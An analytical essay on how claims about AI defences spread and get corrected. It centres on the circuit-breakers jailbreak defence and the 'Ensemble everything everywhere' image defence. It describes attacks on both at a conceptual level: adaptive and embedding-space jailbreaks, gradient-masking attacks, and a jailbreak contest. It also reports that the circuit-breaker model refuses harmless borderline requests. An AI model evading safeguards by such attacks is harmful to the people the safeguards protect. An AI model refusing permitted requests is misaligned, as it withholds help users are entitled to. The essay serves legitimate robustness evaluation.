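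The neurosurgery journal also provides a small demonstration of selection at work. Before the trial, its editors had hand-picked articles to promote, and the promoted ones seemed to draw more views and downloads than the others. When chance did the picking, Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, found no difference in visits, downloads or citations. They suggest that the editors' eye for interesting articles explains the earlier result. (Promoting the interesting ones may also simply work better, as they point out.)

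It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. A tweet in Branch and colleagues' trial brought an average of 18 clicks to the article, and many of the people clicking will never write a paper in that field. The followers of AK and Komatsuzaki presumably include many more people who write AI papers, and who choose what to read from a far larger daily supply. A citation gain from these accounts is therefore plausible, but probably well below the matched ratios. An influencer could test this in a few months by listing papers worth sharing each day and deciding at random whether to post each one.

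The trials agree much more about attention. In Branch and colleagues' experiment, one tweet from one person led to about eleven additional tweets from others over three years. Schmidt and colleagues found online attention scores about three times as high for promoted articles, although these scores count the promotional post itself. Attention matters more than citations for a reader who treats each repost as fresh evidence, because a post about a paper chosen at random can make interest in it appear to be growing, even though the choice had nothing to do with the paper's merits.

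### Whether corrections catch up

Papers get most of their attention early. Among the articles that Branch and colleagues did not promote, 91% of the tweets from the first three years had been posted by about a month into the experiment. A strong attack on a new defence often takes longer than that to appear, so it has to attract attention separately.

Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát studied retractions, the most formal kind of correction, in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022). They tracked 3,851 retracted papers across social media, news sites and other platforms, and compared them with papers from the same journals that had a similar year, number of authors and author standing. After publication, the later-retracted papers drew more attention than the comparison papers, both in the news and on social media. By the time of the retraction, interest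 in the findings had faded and discussion was mostly about the retraction itself, so it came too late to limit the findings' spread.

In this study, Twitter posts expressed more criticism of papers that journals would later retract than of the controls, so some users were raising doubts in public. But this is another matched comparison, and it can't show whether people who saw the original claim also saw the criticism.

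Citations seem just as slow to respond. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used three large projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the general science journals *Nature* and *Science*. Findings that failed to replicate had been cited more than findings that replicated. The difference did not shrink after the failures were published, and only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. If so, a curator who is good at spotting interesting papers may share a less reliable set than one who picks at random.

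Some of these later citations may be harmless, because authors cite papers for many reasons. Trevor Branch, who coordinated the life-science trial, had earlier studied this problem with Jeannette Banobi and Ray Hilborn. For *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), they read papers that cited seven prominent articles other scientists had rebutted in print. The originals were cited 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and only 5% of all citations were critical of the original. Some authors cited a rebuttal as though it supported the article it criticized.

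Nobody appears to have done the same for AI defences, and the result could differ in either direction. Attack papers in machine learning sometimes become famous, as the one that won an award at ICML in 2018 did, and people who build defences have a practical reason to know which earlier ones failed. But a paper whose defence has been broken usually stays online with its original abstract and numbers, without the notice that a retracted article carries.

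### What would measure belief

Finding out what people believe about a defence requires asking them, preferably with a question that has a right answer. Citations, downloads and likes don't measure belief, and many people, including most journalists and policy staff, form a view of a defence without citing anything.

A forecasting contest comes closest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next few years. One was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the measure that RobustBench tracks. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected robust accuracy to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 66.6%. Progress on the other three benchmarks, which measured capabilities, was faster than expected. The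 largest miss was on competition mathematics problems, where they had predicted 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%.

So the forecasters were too optimistic about robustness and too pessimistic about everything else. It is tempting to blame confident announcements, but the contest can't support that. It had a single robustness question, the miss was under four points, and nobody recorded what the forecasters had been reading. They were also predicting a leaderboard score, which is a different thing from judging whether a particular new defence works. The miss is still worth remembering, because it concerned a quantity that had a public history and a fixed test. (The best model on the leaderboard in April 2026, at 73.71%, was only about three points above what they had expected for mid-2022.)

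Surveys measure belief directly, but their questions are usually too general. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach various milestones, how likely very bad outcomes were, and how important and difficult the alignment problem seemed. The answers describe the researchers' views at one time, but can't show whether an announcement changed anyone's mind, because Grace and colleagues did not survey the same people before and after one, or ask about any particular method.

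An experiment could do both. A research team would find 20 new defences whose developers are about to announce them, and recruit 300 people who work on AI research or policy. Each participant would read about all 20. For each defence, the team would randomly assign each participant to see only the abstract and threat model, those plus the developers' thread, or those plus the thread and five reposts. The participant would then estimate the probability that the defence will hold up in a test fixed in advance. In that test, a paid group of skilled attackers would get full knowledge of each defence and two weeks to break it. The defence would hold up if its attack success rate stayed within five percentage points of the announced figure.

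The difference in average probability between the first two groups is the thread's effect on belief. Any further rise in the third group is correlation neglect, since the reposts contain no new tests. Once the attackers finish, the team can also check whether the thread made people more accurate by comparing Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the defence held, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 4 of the 20 defences hold, people who said 35% for every defence would score 0.18, and people who said 55% would score 0.28. Someone who knew only the true base rate and said 20% for every defence would score 0.16.

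A second stage would test whether the attack results correct participants' beliefs. The team would send the results to a random half of the participants, leave the others to see them only if they came across them on their own, and ask everyone again three months later. It could also ask how many of the 20 defences had withstood the attacks, to measure beliefs about the field as well as about single results.

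With twenty defences, the study can detect a shift in belief but can't measure calibration well, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. People in a study also read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed, so reposts could have a larger effect in daily life than the one measured.

Paying the attackers would be the main expense. A cheaper version could use the 22 image defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues re-tested, since the outcomes are already known. The participants would need to be unfamiliar with those defences, such as graduate students in neighbouring fields, and the researchers would have to write threads for any defences that had none.

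## June to December 2024: the circuit breakers announcement and its critics

In June 2024, researchers at Gray Swan AI (a security start-up), Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety announced a defence for language models that they came to call circuit breakers. Unlike most announcements, this one left a record of what a reader expected at the time, because a critic published numerical predictions about the method and later scored some of them himself.

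### How representation rerouting works

As a language model writes each word or piece of a word, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Most safety training works on the model's output and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained this way can still write the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. They trained the representations instead. They reason that the model has to produce similar representations to write the harmful text whatever trick the attacker uses, so a defence that scrambles those representations does not need to anticipate the trick.

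Their main technique, representation rerouting, needs two sets of examples. One contains harmful text. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound alarming and, for models that already refuse well, examples of proper refusals. The team kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy against it. Let r(x) be the original model's representation of an example x, and r′(x) the trained model's. For a harmful example, the loss is

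L_s = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))),

where the cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes the new representation away from the old one until they are at right angles, and the maximum with zero stops it from pushing any further. For an ordinary example, the loss is the distance between the two representations,

L_r = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖₂,

which training keeps small so that the model goes on behaving as before.

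Suppose the original model represents a harmful answer as the two-dimensional vector (3, 4). If the trained model represents it as (4, 3), the cosine similarity and the loss are both 0.96, so training continues. At (4, −3), both are zero. The later layers then receive a signal unrelated to the harmful answer, and the model produces a refusal or gibberish.

The total loss at step t of T is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training starts with only the rerouting loss, L_s, and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

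### What the team reported

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. The table gives their results for Llama-3. The attack figures cover ten settings, one of which is the harmful request with no attack.

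| Measure | Original Llama-3 | With rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Attack success, worst setting | 91.2% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| Conversation benchmark (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

Rerouting cut the average by 90% for Llama-3 and 87% for Mistral, with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Cygnet scored 0.0% in nine of the ten settings. The paper describes Cygnet's improvement as roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the two averages differ by a factor of about 48.

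An average also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try every setting and keep whatever works. With rerouting, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one setting must lie between 9.6%, if the same requests succeeded every time, and 38.4%, if no request succeeded twice. For the original model it was at least 91.2%, so the improvement is large either way.

The method also reduced compliance with harmful requests in two other settings. When attackers could alter the picture shown to a model that reads images, compliance fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. When a model was forced to begin its reply by using a software tool, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The abstract describes the system as able to "reliably withstand" the image attacks, which is generous because the model still complied with about one in seven harmful requests.

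Several of the attacks used full access to the defended model, so this was more than a static evaluation. But they were all general-purpose methods, not adaptive attacks on rerouting. Zou and colleagues also state that they considered only harmful content and single-turn conversations.

### The announcement and Roger's reply

Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author and the director of the Center for AI Safety, had given a preview on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Writing as Dan H, he said that robustness now seemed "much more tractable" for language models, although progress on images had been extraordinarily slow. He then posted the paper on Twitter and, by his later account, said that jailbreak robustness was looking easier than expected and that this was affecting his priorities quite a bit.

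That remark is about the state of the field and is not a finding of the paper, but it came from someone with inside knowledge and a record in the area, so readers had some reason to give it weight. At least one reader, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, went further. He posted that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of 2024, and said the paper had made him willing to say so publicly. His forecast prompted a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, called *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). In that market, "solved" meant roughly that a company could offer a model with dangerous capabilities to the public and be reasonably certain that users would not access them.

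The Center for AI Safety was more guarded with general readers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #38* called the results promising and warned that no single approach was likely to be a perfect, permanent solution. (It gave the reduction for Llama-3 as 87%, which is the figure for Mistral.)

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong that hype should wait until outsiders could examine the method and compare it with simpler ones such as probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's representations and flags those that look harmful, so that a developer can stop the reply. Roger argued that a model with circuit breakers must be doing something similar internally. It has to detect harmful content before it can scramble its own states, so a good probe should be able to detect that content too. He also thought this part of the field had a record of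 overselling complicated techniques. He cited an earlier method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, developed by some of the same researchers, which outsiders had simplified within days.

He then put numbers on his doubts:

1. 70% that probing, done well with the same data, would match or beat circuit breakers.
2. 70% that a year later no AI lab would be using anything closer to circuit breakers than to probing or adversarial training.
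3. 80% that someone would find good text-only jailbreaks within three months for whatever the team open-sourced.
4. 50% that someone would do so within three months for whatever the team offered the public through an interface.

Roger later clarified that the last two concerned only Cygnet, since the paper itself showed that rerouting alone was imperfect. He expected the team to agree with most of these numbers, and said he mainly disagreed with the hype.

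Hendrycks answered that the team had never called jailbreaks solved "once and for all". He said they had found a jailbreak themselves after about a week of trying by hand, while experienced jailbreakers they had invited had a very hard time. He did not accept responsibility for the hype, which he considered inevitable for established researchers, and pointed out that he had not even written a blog post. He also disputed the example of the earlier method, saying that its simplification had removed one term from a formula without affecting performance.

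The third prediction puzzled Hendrycks because it left a 20% chance that nobody would break the model in three months, which he said would be the most amazing advance in robustness ever. He would have counted surviving more than a day as a tremendous advance. The critic was more optimistic than Hendrycks on this point, which suggests that much of their quarrel was about tone. But a reader who saw only Hendrycks's tweet would not have known that he expected the model to be broken so soon.

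Hendrycks conceded that a probe might perform about as well, and said he might test one that weekend and add the result to the paper.

### The probing comparison

The team did run that test, and released the results with their code in July. They trained probes on the same examples and set the threshold so that the probes interrupted about as many harmless conversations as rerouting did. Across five settings on Llama-3, attacks succeeded an average of 9.0% of the time with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the three figures were 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%.

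As Zou and colleagues say in the paper, the comparison even favoured the probes, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to fool them. If they had tried, the gap would probably have been wider.

Roger scored his first prediction as false. He also spent a day running the released code and was more impressed than he had expected. He found that the linear probe was reasonable, the training data was much better than earlier datasets of its kind, and the defended model handled harmful requests well even when they were unlike those in its training data. A more expressive classifier he tried did worse than the linear probe. He concluded that the hype had been somewhat justified, and that he was slightly worse at predicting machine learning results than he had thought.

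Roger still expected a draw if probes received as much effort as rerouting. The team also had not tried ordinary adversarial training on their new dataset, so better data could explain some of rerouting's advantage over the adversarially trained model in the paper, though he was 80% confident that rerouting would win that comparison too. He also noticed that the defended model usually refused at the start and seldom broke off partway through a harmful answer, which is the behavior the paper's opening diagram suggests.

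### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had checked this on 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues noted that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

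The research group Confirm Labs used a harder test, OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that sound as if they might be harmful. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, posted on 15 July 2024, the group reported that refusals on this benchmark rose from 4% to 38.5%. When asked why this looked so much worse than the figure in the circuit breakers paper, one member ran five models on samples of both papers' prompts.

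| Model | Refused on WildChat | Refused on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3 with rerouting | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The team's WildChat figures held up, but the comparison with Claude was misleading. The Confirm Labs researcher read the replies and found that many of Claude's refusals on WildChat had nothing to do with danger. Claude declined to write about copyrighted characters, for instance, or asked for clarification, which the automatic scorer counted as refusing. On prompts that only sounded dangerous, the model with circuit breakers refused far more often than the other models. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked how to get treatment "without breaking the law".

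Others questioned how much this mattered. One commenter thought it acceptable for the model to refuse to help install software when the user makes a point of saying that nothing illicit is involved. Another pointed out that the model did more than react to keywords, since it recognised a veiled request about killing one's boss and harmful requests in French.

WildChat is the better guide to how often an average user would notice the defence, which is occasionally. OR-Bench shows which borderline requests the defence treats as harmful. The Confirm Labs researcher argued that treating more of these requests as harmful is the easiest way to stop more attacks, so part of the gain in robustness may have come from extra caution. The benchmarks behind the paper's claim of nearly unchanged capability could not detect that caution, because they consist mostly of exam-style questions that no model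 would refuse. The same researcher still called the paper a major step forward.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers* also reported two weaknesses in the defence. The group found the first, which they called moderate, by slightly varying the kind of attack used in the circuit breakers paper. A commenter objected that they had tuned and tested this attack on a single request, and that a defence should be judged by how much extra work it makes for attackers. The second weakness was more serious. With access to the model's internal states, the group could easily produce prompts that broke the defence, even when they required the prompts to read as fluent text. Roger had suggested that a proper test would need an adaptive attack like this one.

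### Cygnet

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024 and offered Cygnet in a free chat interface. *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* (Gray Swan, 2024) describes the model as "significantly more resilient" than the Llama model it was built on. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker reported breaking it, which by one account took three hours. An anonymous commenter on the Manifold market replied that the jailbreaker had had early access for weeks.

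If the commenter is right, Cygnet took much more effort to break than the headline suggested. That would fit Hendrycks's account of how hard it was for invited experts to break.

The model did better in a contest with more participants. In August the company announced a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in bounties, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. In September, while the contest was still running, Hendrycks posted that three models remained unbroken after attempts by a field of about 500 registrants, and that all three used circuit breakers with related techniques. Someone on the Manifold market replied with an example of a Cygnet model refusing to explain how to grow roses, and suggested adding a helpfulness score to the leaderboard. Without that score, the contest could not show whether a model was well defended or just overcautious.

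### The 100% result and its threat model

Also in July, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler revisited one of the paper's own tests, in which an attack had succeeded on 9.6% of requests to Llama-3 with rerouting. They thought the attack's search had been poorly configured, and a better configuration raised the success rate to 51.7%. Generating several replies for each attack instead of one raised it to 100%. For Mistral, the rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% and then to 100%.

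These numbers depend on how strictly someone judges the replies. Roger had run the same kind of attack on 50 requests and got success rates of 50% and 56%. He later realised that he had relied on an automated judge, while the team had also checked the judge's verdicts by hand. A difference in judging could also account for some of the rise that Schwinn and Geisler found.

Their threat model is unusual. A language model first converts each token into a fixed vector, called its embedding. Someone using a chatbot can choose only which tokens to send, but an attacker in embedding space can feed the model any vectors, including ones that match no token. This requires a copy of the model's weights and a computer to run it on. A person who has both could usually remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so the attack adds little to the danger of real misuse. Zou and colleagues had themselves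 called the threat model unrealistically strong.

So the 100% figure does not show that someone typing into a chat window would get harmful answers. But it is strong evidence against Zou and colleagues' claim in the paper that their approach removes the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, while other defences only patch particular weaknesses. If the right input vectors bring the harmful answer back every time, the model still has that ability, and the defence has made it harder to reach.

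For ordinary use, the question is how much harder circuit breakers make an attack. John Hughes, a researcher, measured how success rates change when an attacker limited to ordinary inputs makes thousands of attempts, and found some evidence in the defence's favour. Success rises with the number of attempts along a fairly regular curve. Some defences only shift this curve, so that the attacker needs a fixed multiple of the original attempts. Circuit breakers also changed its slope a little, which would make the multiple grow as the attacker aims for a higher success rate. The distinction between attackers limited to ordinary inputs and those who can manipulate the weights has held up more generally. *State of Jailbreaks*, a later talk about testing AI companies' safeguards, reports that some protections on closed models had improved, although all were still breakable, and that there had been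 much less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table lists the public forecasts, including two smaller ones that Roger made in the course of his argument.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | Probing matches or beats circuit breakers | 70% | False |
| Roger | A variant of one attack works about four times faster | 50% | False |
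| Roger | A standard text attack does at least as well against probes as against circuit breakers | 80% | True in the team's figures (11.6% against a linear probe, 2.5% against rerouting, on Llama-3) |
| Roger | Good jailbreaks within three months for an open-sourced Cygnet | 80% | Unclear, since the public used Cygnet through a chat interface |
| Roger | The same for a publicly available Cygnet | 50% | Apparently true, in July |
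| Roger | No lab uses something closer to circuit breakers within a year | 70% | Hard to check, since labs don't publish all their safety methods |
| Dalrymple | Jailbreaks solved by the end of 2024 | None, but he expected it | False; the related market stood at 4% in December |
| Hendrycks | Jailbreak robustness is easier than expected | None | Cannot be scored |

On the four of Roger's predictions with a fairly clear outcome, his Brier score is 0.26, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Four predictions are far too few to judge a forecaster by. It is more telling that Roger could be shown to be wrong, admitted it prominently and explained what he had missed, all within about a month. Hendrycks's remark had a wider reach and more influence on at least one reader, but it had no number, date or test attached, so nobody can say whether it was right. (Stating probabilities in public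 is one of the norms that people have since proposed for claims like these.)

Hendrycks made a more useful commitment when he raised the possibility of a probing test and the team then published one. Releasing the code mattered at least as much, because it let Roger change his mind in a day and let Confirm Labs find, within a few days, problems that the team's own tests had missed.

The paper's claims of a large reduction in the success of general-purpose attacks and of an advantage over simple probes held up under this scrutiny. The claim that the method preserved the model's usefulness held up only on benchmarks that don't test for needless refusals. The strongest claim, that the method takes away the ability to produce harmful output, did not hold up. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS on 13 December, where the programme still listed it under its first title, *Improving Alignment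 and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, a later page on the company's website, calls circuit breakers "the first adversarially robust alignment technique" without mentioning a threat model. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers.

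## August 2024 to February 2025: a defence refuted by an attack that had its own error

In August 2024, two months after the circuit breakers announcement, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan presented an image-classifier defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. In November, a team of experienced attackers reported that they had cut its accuracy to almost zero. Fort then found that their attack had changed the images far more than the rules allowed. The attackers fixed the error, and the defence still failed, though less completely.

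### How the defence combines its predictions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, base their defence on a difference between human and machine vision. People see an object through a stream of slightly different views because their eyes constantly make small movements, while a classifier usually gets one still picture. The defence therefore gives the classifier four copies of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the copies are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

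The defence also uses the classifier's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple probe on each layer to predict the label from that layer alone. When an attack made the final layer label a dog as a car, the probes on earlier layers mostly still predicted "dog". The defence combines these predictions in what Fort and Lakshminarayanan call a self-ensemble, so an attacker has to fool many layers at once.

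The votes then have to be combined. With a simple average, an attacker can push one predictor to an extreme score and drag the result along. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, is meant to prevent this, and has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
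3. For each class, take the median across predictors (or, for the layers of one model, the k-th highest score). The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose three predictors score a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third. The numbers are invented.

| Predictor | Scores for cat, dog, truck | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
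| Second | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| Third (fooled) | 2, 1, 12 | −10, −11, 0 | −10, −10, 0 |
| Combined | Average: 3.7, 2.3, 4.3 | | Median: 0, −1, −4 |

The average picks truck, while CrossMax picks cat. A plain median of the raw scores would also have picked cat here, but it did badly against real attacks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separately trained networks and allowed changes of up to 4/255, the median alone kept 4% accuracy, CrossMax kept 22%, and CrossMax with its first two steps swapped kept 0%.

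In the same example, raising the third predictor's truck score from 12 to 13 leaves the combined result unchanged, so an attacker who follows the gradient learns nothing from that predictor. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage, because the predictor that decides the outcome keeps changing as the attacker works. But it could equally be gradient masking, which hides misclassified pictures from the usual search.

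They did consider gradient masking. In one model they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. When they also removed the two subtractions, accuracy was 40.6%. They would have expected a much larger drop if masking had been responsible, so they concluded that it very likely was not. But these tests changed only how the defence combined its predictions, so they could not rule out masking by the random noise.

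### The claimed figures and the readable attacks

The paper reports robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, at the usual ε of 8/255. The best adversarially trained models on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training raised the new defence's accuracy to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues had re-tested 22 defences, and only forms of adversarial training had held up, so a method that worked without it would have been a real change for the field.

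Even before anyone attacked the defence, its reported figures were weaker evidence than they appeared. The 72% came from 128 test pictures, of which the classifier got 92 right, so the margin of error was about eight points either way. It was also the score for three self-ensembles combined, while a single one scored 53%. For CIFAR-100, the paper gives a headline accuracy of 48% but also lists lower accuracies of 40.6% and 37.3% for the two attacks in the test suite. The gap probably comes from the defence's randomness, since a picture that fools the classifier once may be labelled correctly when the classifier runs again with different noise. If every successful attack had counted, the defence would have scored below the best existing model instead of above it.

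The paper's other evidence was visual. An attack on an ordinary classifier looks like faint static to a person. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed a picture of a cloud until their classifier labelled it a mountain, the cloud's white became snow and a dark ridge appeared beneath it. A pear became two apples. This suggested that the classifier relied on the same features people do, and if an attacker has to draw a mountain to get that label, changes too small to notice shouldn't fool the classifier. Their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis is that a model whose attacks usually make sense to people will also be robust. Even the team that later broke the defence called the visual evidence perhaps more convincing than the test scores.

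But pictures like these show only where the gradient leads. A shapeless pattern that the gradient doesn't point to might fool the same classifier with a much smaller change. The demonstration that produced the cloud and the pear also allowed changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the standard bound. The paper itself gives another reason to doubt the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable pictures out of ordinary, undefended classifiers too, by building the attack from several resolutions at once and adding noise and jitter, so working at several resolutions can apparently produce readable attacks whether or not the classifier is robust.

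### From a thread to a lecture hall

Fort explained the paper in a thread on X. The Lifeboat Foundation's website reposted Fort and Lakshminarayanan's abstract under a summary that included the phrase "adversarial robustness + interpretability for free".

On 29 August Fort made a broader case in an Alignment Forum post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), calling the problem "a baby version of general AI alignment" in the full title. He argued that both tasks involve conveying something in people's heads to a machine, and that in both, static tests miss rare failures. He also wrote that the method matched or beat the best known robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computing power. Someone who believed the post would therefore have thought that a small version of the alignment problem was starting to be solved, beyond the method's score on tiny pictures.

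The post also appeared on LessWrong, and the Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts read aloud, released an episode of *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*. Fort presented the work in Prague on 17 October (Fort, 2024, *Adversariální útoky*) and lectured at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, in November. The repost and the podcast brought the claim to new people but included no new test of it.

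In the forum post, Fort had quoted Nicholas Carlini, who told alignment researchers that his own field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also thanked Carlini in their paper for useful discussions. Three months later, Carlini helped break the defence.

### The first critique and its bug

On 22 November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, with Florian Tramèr as senior author, reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that standard adaptive attacks cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. They blamed gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines its predictions. Their starting figure of 62% was lower than the 72% claimed in the defence's paper, presumably because of the version they attacked, which according to Fort was a weaker one based on his public demonstration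 notebook.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked how much each picture changed, and got inconsistent results. He then looked at the attackers' code, which was in a private repository, and described the error he found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code correctly limited the changes within each round to 8/255. But it measured them from the previous round's picture instead of the original. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four.

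Twenty rounds could in principle add up to a change of 160/255, which is nearly two-thirds of the range from dark to bright and enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square.

In their correction, Zhang and colleagues put the error at 10 times the permitted change, while Fort puts it at up to 20 times. They may be describing different quantities. Twenty times is the most that 20 rounds could produce, while the altered picture Fort printed as an example had changed by 83/255, about ten times the limit. With either factor, the 4% and 1% figures were not valid measurements at ε = 8/255.

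The attackers admitted the mistake quickly. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed by email on 10 December, and two days later Tramèr wrote on X, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

### What remained after the correction

Zhang and colleagues published the corrected critique on 4 February 2025, adding a notice about the bug and thanking Fort. With the changes limited to 8/255, their attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They also added results from a second team, which had evaluated the defence with its own attack at about the same time.

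Their main conclusion still held because it did not depend on reducing accuracy to zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed to rival the best adversarially trained models, but 11% is far below 73.71% and even the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, one of the ICLR defences from 2018. The diagnosis of gradient masking also held, because a better-adapted search, now within the bound, found many misclassified pictures that the original tests had missed.

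It is harder to judge how much the remaining robustness matters. An ordinary classifier scores 0% under attack, so 14% on CIFAR-100 is an improvement. The 11% on CIFAR-10 is only one point above what a program would score under any attack by giving every picture the same label. Both figures are upper limits, so the true robustness may be lower.

Fort considers the remaining robustness meaningful. He attacked a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of a large network, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with the changes properly bounded. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence. He showed his EPFL audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels to choose from. The classifier had labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and the audience mostly made the same mistakes.

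This objection to the scoring rule is fair, since a picture that looks like a road is no longer a clear picture of a house. But two pictures can't show how common such cases are. For the objection to explain the whole fall from 48% to 14%, about a third of all the test pictures would have to look like something else to people after a change of 8/255. That explanation is even less plausible on CIFAR-10, where the best adversarially trained model still classifies nearly three-quarters of the pictures correctly under attacks of the same size.

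Meanwhile, a third party, Jabary (2025), had been working with the code that Fort and Lakshminarayanan released. Jabary's master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, dated 1 January, found the approach promising but concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was still out of reach without adversarial training, which is close to the opposite of "for free".

### What a reader could have believed at each date

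The table shows the robust accuracy figures that a reader following the dispute would have seen. The figures are not all for the same version of the defence.

| Date | News | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | Original paper | 72% | 48% |
| 22 November 2024 | First critique | 4% | 1% |
| 12 December 2024 | Tramèr acknowledges the bug | Critique's figure void | Critique's figure void |
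| 22 January 2025 | Fort's note | No new figure | Above 20% (preliminary, stronger version) |
| 4 February 2025 | Corrected critique | 11% | 14% |

On 12 December, the right response to Tramèr's apology was to go back to whatever estimate was reasonable in August, because an attack that breaks the rules is hardly evidence either way. Going by the 22 earlier defences, that was about a 13% chance that the defence would hold up. The estimate was easiest to get wrong on this date, since someone who saw the apology might well have concluded that the defence was sound after all. *Ensemble everything everywhere* was also a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that month, with an abstract that still claimed significant robustness, but this shouldn't have moved the estimate much.

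Fort's January note should have further lowered confidence in the original claim, even though he wrote it to defend the method. The original paper had reported 46% for a self-ensemble of this kind on CIFAR-100. If the ensemble had scored close to that under his own bounded attack, he would presumably have reported a figure much higher than "above 20%". So a careful reader could have given up on the claim two weeks before the corrected critique appeared.

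### Checking an attack

Few readers had much reason to doubt the first critique, because Carlini and Tramèr had broken many defences before and the field's history made the result unsurprising. The person who did check it had the most to lose if it was right. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that attack code needs testing too.

This kind of refutation is easy to check. Anyone who has the original and altered pictures can subtract one from the other, look at the largest difference, and run the classifier on the altered ones. A single line of code comparing each final picture with its original would have caught this bug before publication, and releasing a hundred pictures would have let outsiders catch it the same day.

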